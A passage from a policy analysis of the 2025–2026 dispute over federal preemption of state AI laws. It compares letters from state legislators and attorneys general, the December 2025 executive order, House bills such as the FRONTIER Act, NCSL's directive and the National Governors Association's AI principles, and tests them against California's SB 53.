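Legislators from 43 states signed another letter, which ARI publicised. They urged Congress to keep any language that would curtail state action on AI out of the NDAA, and warned that a blanket ban would "abruptly cut off active democratic debate in statehouses". MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* gives a total of more than 290 signers, but the party breakdown of 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent adds up to 280, the figure that CIO Dive also reported.

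Republicans made up 37% of the signers, down from half in June. Some may have become less willing to oppose their party's leaders, but the organisers also had only about a week to collect signatures after Scalise's plan became public. The totals alone are not enough to choose between these explanations.

That same week, on 25 November, 36 attorneys general also wrote to oppose a blanket moratorium (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025). The next day NASCIO (2025) objected that the plan's backers were presenting it as a way to protect children online, when 45 states already had laws against AI-generated or computer-edited child sexual abuse material. Its executive director, Doug Robinson, asked congressional leaders to reject preemption in the defence bill "or any other legislative vehicle". Congress again did not pass a moratorium.

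### The December 2025 executive order

By then the White House was preparing to act without Congress. A draft order leaked on 20 November, and work on it seemed to pause while Congress considered the defence bill, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). NASCIO publicly opposed any order that would remove states' authority to enforce their AI laws. Trump signed the final version on 11 December.

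Trump justified his executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), by citing the need for American dominance in AI. According to AGORA's summary, *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws, called for a review of those laws, and put conditions on broadband and other federal funding.

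The order also required White House advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt state AI laws. Arroyo notes in Lawfare that the draft was to exempt state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and the state government's own purchasing. The purchasing exemption would protect a power that governors exercise directly through their agencies, but most legislation on private companies would not be exempt.

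This time NCSL and CSG signed together, joining groups representing cities, mayors and technology officers on 19 December in NASCIO's *Joint Statement on the Presidential Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025). The signers wrote that the order overlooked years of bipartisan work in the states, created "uncertainty around federal funding" and could lead to costly lawsuits. They urged the president to reconsider and to work with states and localities on "a strong, unified framework". Unlike the June letter, the statement did not ask Washington to rule out preemption.

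| Association | Members | Letter to Congress, 26 June | Statement on the order, 19 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGA | Governors | No | No |
| NCSL | State legislators and staff | No, but sent its own letters in May and June | Yes |
| CSG | Officials of all three state branches | Yes | Yes |
| National Association of Counties | Counties | Yes | No |
| National League of Cities | Cities | Yes | Yes |
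| US Conference of Mayors | Mayors | Yes | Yes |
| International City/County Management Association | City and county managers | Yes | No |
| NASCIO | State chief information officers | Yes | Yes |

All of these except NASCIO belong to the "Big Seven". The NGA is the only one of the seven missing from both texts.

### The working group that the associations asked for

The December signers proposed an Intergovernmental AI Working Group, which would have included federal officials, unlike the multistate working group. Federal, state and local officials would look for state ideas that could inform national policy while respecting states' rights. In their statement, the signers did not say who would appoint the members, whether the governors would be members, or whether the administration would have to consult the group before challenging a state law.

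A month later, Robinson was still asking for collaboration instead of preemption, according to Route Fifty's *AI preemption 'top of mind' for state, local tech leaders* (2026). Robinson suggested "perhaps" a federal floor that states could build on, but described a major divide in congressional committees over that approach. There is no sign that the administration created the group. To do so, it would have had to bring in the states' associations to help design a framework while a new task force prepared to sue states.

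### The NGA's silence

The NGA has not publicly explained its absence from either text. Its 2026 summary of White House policy, *In Summary*, describes the December order's aims and concern about a patchwork of state laws without endorsing or opposing them.

The most likely explanation is that the governors were divided, though this is an inference. It is strongest for June 2025, when Polis, the sitting chair, wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws for several years and Stitt, the next chair, signed a letter against the moratorium. An association that works by consensus could hardly have adopted either view. Both governors acted in their own names, and the statements from Polis's office did not mention the NGA.

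The evidence for December is thinner. By then Stitt chaired the NGA, and the governors objecting most openly were Republicans. Cox, DeSantis and Sanders spoke against the planned order, and Pluribus News' *Trump's AI preemption push sparks GOP outcry in states* reports that Republican attorneys general and lawmakers did too. Democratic governors said little. Truthout's *Why Are Dem Governors Staying Silent About Trump's Attack* (2025) raises the possibility that industry lobbying was responsible, citing a closed-door meeting in Phoenix between technology lobbyists and governors who reportedly included Gavin Newsom and Wes Moore, then the NGA's vice chair.

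The meeting does not show why they kept quiet. Newsom, Polis and Lamont had all resisted AI bills in their own states, for reasons that predated the meeting. A joint NGA statement would have needed support from Democrats who doubted some of these laws and from Republicans willing to criticise their president through a bipartisan association. The NGA did not publish its own AI principles until 22 November 2026, in *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026).

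## The governors' principles of 2026 compared with the legislators' position

For most of 2026 the NGA worked on AI and jobs and kept out of the dispute over preemption. Governors could agree to help workers without first deciding who should regulate AI companies. In January the NGA set up a working group of governors' advisers, with meetings every two months leading to a roadmap for governors in November (National Governors Association, *NGA Launches Working Group on AI & the Future of Work*). On 31 July it announced that it would promote state AI policy with RAISE US, a non-partisan organisation that helps workers through the change to an AI economy (Peck, 2026, *NGA, RAISE US Announce $1 Million Partnership*).

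### Federal proposals from March to July

On 20 March the White House published recommendations for the national AI law that the December 2025 executive order had called for. The White House wanted a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). States could still decide where data centres go, set rules for their own agencies' use of AI, and enforce traditional laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. But they could not "unduly burden" residents who used AI for something that would be lawful without it, as Government Technology reported.

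The National Governors Association summarised the framework but is not known to have supported or opposed it.

On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more detailed proposal in the House, a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to a LawAI commentary, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption. Trahan cited the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with groundbreaking cyber abilities, as a reason for joining.

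Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the draft's new federal requirements for frontier AI (the most advanced models), which cover transparency, safety incidents, whistleblowers and independent verification. In return, Section 121 would bar state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. States could still regulate how people and companies used AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

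### The legislators' letter of 16 June

Twelve days later, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter asking Congress to reject the preemption clause. ARI, which had coordinated the legislators' letter of June 2025, published this one too (ARI, 2026). The lead signers were Michael Moore of Massachusetts, Trahan's state, and Louis Blessing of Ohio. Twenty-eight signers were from Vermont and only one, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was from California, which already had a law on frontier developers.

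At least seven of the signers had also signed a letter against the 2025 moratorium: Brandon Guffey, Liz Larson, Katie Fry Hester, James Maroney, Robert Rodriguez, Monique Priestley and Wayne Harper. The full overlap is probably much larger, but the letter does not identify repeat signers. It had fewer signers than either of the two 2025 campaigns. This could be because a narrower and shorter ban drew less opposition, or because there was little time to collect names.

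The signers warned that the clause could block laws against training models on copyrighted works or child abuse material. They said it could also block laws meant to stop developers from building AI that discriminates against workers or homebuyers. They expected technology companies to cite it in court to challenge state laws that Congress had not meant it to cover.

They also complained that the draft would override state laws "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections". That was only partly right, because the draft did contain federal duties for frontier models. But the preemption clause also covered other models, so a state could lose a rule on training data or bias for those models, and no comparable federal rule would replace it.

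On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced a separate bill drawn from the draft, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that vary with the size of the developer and include independent audits and incident reports. Section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in the areas of risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill would preserve general laws, rules for those who deploy or use AI, protections for minors and the states' own purchasing. The bill met part of the legislators' objection, because a state law on copyrighted training data does not obviously fall into any of the three barred areas.

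### What NCSL wants from Congress

NCSL took its AI policy to its summit in Chicago at the end of July. NCSL's *Policy Directives and Resolutions* (2026) contains the text put to members, an amended directive from the two co-chairs of its technology committee, Cindy Ryu of Washington and Paul Cutler of Utah. Cutler had signed the June letter. The book does not record the vote, but NCSL's 2025 directive against preemption would have remained in place even if the amendments had failed.

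The 2026 text opposes "any attempt by Congress, federal agencies or the administration" to preempt state AI laws. But NCSL does want federal law to establish a "strong baseline" of privacy, transparency and human oversight that states can build on. It also asks for transition periods and for savings clauses, which keep certain state laws in force alongside a federal law.

NCSL also asks for federal rules on the most advanced models. It wants Congress to require developers to report on models that pose significant risks to national security or public safety. It also wants mandatory evaluations before release, including tests of whether a system could help someone cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. However, NCSL asks only for a voluntary database for incidents.

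The directive is less hostile to industry than its opening might suggest. NCSL wants rules aimed at particular uses with "clear and demonstrable risks", and asks Congress to keep the federal baseline for high-risk uses narrow. Legislators who want broad protections and those who worry about the burden on companies can both find something to agree with, which matters because NCSL needs the support of three-quarters of the delegations present.

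### The Governors Council and its six principles

Around 1 October Wes Moore of Maryland, by then the NGA's chair, told the Associated Press that he was forming a bipartisan group on AI with his Republican vice chair, Mike Braun of Indiana. President Trump and technology executives had just signed a voluntary accord on AI reviews, which Trump called "morally binding". Moore was not satisfied with the accord and criticised Congress for leaving Washington without acting. He said that without federal leadership "the governors cannot just sit on our hands", as Sloan reported.

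The group became the Governors Council to Secure American AI Dominance. Josh Stein of North Carolina, a Democrat, and Spencer Cox of Utah, a Republican, joined Moore and Braun in leading it. Cox had signed the Republican governors' letter against the moratorium in 2025, but Braun had not. In February 2026 Cox was still defending a state role in regulating some aspects of AI development and use, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Republican governor asserts states’ right to legislate AI* (2026).

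On 22 November the NGA published the council's principles. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘Humans must stay in control’*, summarises them as follows:

- The federal government should address national and international risks as companies develop AI. States should keep the flexibility to protect people and to govern how people and organisations use AI.
- Policy should advance innovation and also protect the public.
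- Governments should help workers who face disruption.
- Safeguards should match credible, evidence-based risks, and governments should review them regularly as the technology changes.
- Federal and state rules should not duplicate or conflict with each other.
- Rules should not favour large companies or keep smaller ones out of the market.

The first principle matters most in the dispute with Congress. It divides authority between Washington and the states in roughly the same way as the June House draft, which would have removed the states' authority over AI development but left them authority over its use. However, the governors did not endorse the draft's three-year ban. According to *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (Charles, 2026), they warned that they would judge any attempt at preemption against the NGA's existing Principles of Federalism. In a Bloomberg interview, the four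 leaders urged Congress to be careful about overriding state laws.

The governors were more specific about safety. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reports that the plan calls for independent safety reviews of advanced models and would require developers to report serious security breaches and safety incidents. These duties would fall on the companies that build the models, so under the governors' division of federal and state roles, they would mostly be a federal responsibility.

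The National Governors Association described the principles as a way to "promote consistency across state frameworks" and to inform the incoming Congress. There is no known vote on them by all the governors. They are the NGA's published position, but how they were adopted is less well documented than how NCSL's members approve a directive.

### Where the two positions differ

| Question | NGA principles | NCSL directive |
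|---|---|---|
| Who governs model development? | Mainly Washington, for national and international risks | Washington sets requirements for the riskiest models, and states can add to them |
| Who governs use? | States, within their own responsibilities | States, above a narrow federal baseline for high-risk uses |
| Floor or ceiling? | Open, with any preemption judged against the NGA's Principles of Federalism | Floor |
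| Should states' rules be consistent? | Yes, this is a stated aim | Federal-state coordination towards shared goals, with freedom to differ |
| Who reports safety incidents? | Developers must report serious ones | Reporting to a federal database is voluntary |
| Whom should Congress consult? | States, with governors included in the discussions | States throughout the process, with state lawmakers involved |

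Both associations want a federal law on the most dangerous models and want states to keep regulating everyday uses of AI. The governors ask for more regulation on incident reports than the legislators do. The main disagreement is over whether a state could go further once Congress has set rules for developers. NCSL would allow it, and the governors have not said whether they would.

The governors have a good practical argument for leaving the regulation of AI development to the federal government. A model trained in one state is soon used in all of them, and few states could test it for weapons risks or assess classified evidence about it. A federal agency could also act against a model directly. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that defied a federal order over an imminent catastrophic risk could face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's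 *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A small developer could also follow one set of duties more easily than fifty. Existing federal powers are a poor substitute for a statute. The LawAI commentary describes some of them as legally questionable, ill-suited to frontier AI and lacking due process for the company.

Legislators are concerned that Congress might take over the regulation of AI development and then do little. As the Senate entered its last week before the midterms, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass dealt with electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Three years is also a long time in this field; three years before the House draft appeared, the multistate working group had not yet met. A federal floor would let a state respond to a new danger while Congress was still deciding what to do.

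The boundary between development and use is also hard to apply. Suppose a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm. A state could require the app to check users' ages, which looks like a rule about use, or require the developer to test the model for such answers before releasing it, which looks like a rule about development. Both laws would protect children, which the governors want states to do, but under their division the second might be the federal government's responsibility.

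If every state builds on the federal baseline that NCSL wants, companies will still face different rules in different states, and the directive does little to address that. NCSL's opposition to "any" preemption is also awkward, because a federal minimum could displace weaker state rules. Its request for a strong baseline suggests that it would accept this, but the directive does not address the case.

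### How California's SB 53 would fare

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is a useful test because it regulates frontier developers directly. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they use national and international standards and industry best practices in their frontier AI policies, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order as States Implement AI Laws*. New York's similar law takes effect a year later.

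Imagine that Congress requires every such developer to publish a short summary of its safety practices, while California continues to require the full framework.

Under NCSL's policy, the federal summary would be the minimum, California could continue to require more, and Congress should include a savings clause to make that certain.

The NGA principles don't settle whether California's SB 53 should yield to a federal publication duty. SB 53 deals with large-scale risks from AI developers, which the governors would assign to the federal government, and two overlapping publication duties look like the duplication they want to avoid. A governor could use both points to argue that SB 53 should yield. But California could answer that the full framework protects its residents and doesn't conflict with the federal summary, since a company can publish both. The governors' warning against overriding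 state laws would support California. Until Congress acts, the principles give no reason to stop enforcing SB 53.

The June draft would probably have put California's SB 53 at risk. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the draft's wording could preempt the existing state laws on frontier developers. It is less clear whether the phrase "specifically regulating the development" covers SB 53. The law applies to developers and concerns how they manage risk, but a lawyer for California could argue that requiring them to publish a document does not regulate how they build models. A court would have had to decide, perhaps during the three-year period.

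The FRONTIER Act covers SB 53's subject more directly, because risk transparency is one of the three areas in which the Act limits the states. Its effect on SB 53 depends on the meaning of "new". If the word means obligations a state adopts after the federal law, SB 53 stays in force but California cannot strengthen it. If it means anything beyond what federal law requires, California could lose the full framework and keep only the federal summary.

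Trahan has since moved towards the legislators' position. On 19 November, three days before the NGA published its principles, Trahan's office released a new explanation of the bill that called for "floor preemption", under which California's full framework would survive in this example. Other cases would be harder, and Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide which law is more protective. If the federal law required an outside audit but only a short summary, and California required a long framework but no audit, each law would be stronger in one respect.

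### After the principles

By the end of November Congress had passed none of these proposals. On the day the principles appeared, Obernolte said that major parts of the package had cleared committees and were waiting for a House floor vote, and that "we actually could get this done this year", according to Charles. The NGA had addressed its principles to the incoming Congress, so a vote in December could come before governors had much chance to influence the text. Democrats take control of the House in January, which should improve the prospects of a bill that sets a federal minimum standard.

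The NGA is not known to have consulted NCSL, CSG or the multistate working group on the principles, and none of the three is known to have replied. CSG has no known 2026 position on preemption, and its last documented statement on the subject is the one it signed with NCSL in December 2025. The principles were less than two weeks old in early December 2026, so the lack of a reply is weak evidence of what legislators think of them. The lack of known consultation matters more, because governors cannot make state laws consistent without the legislatures that write them.
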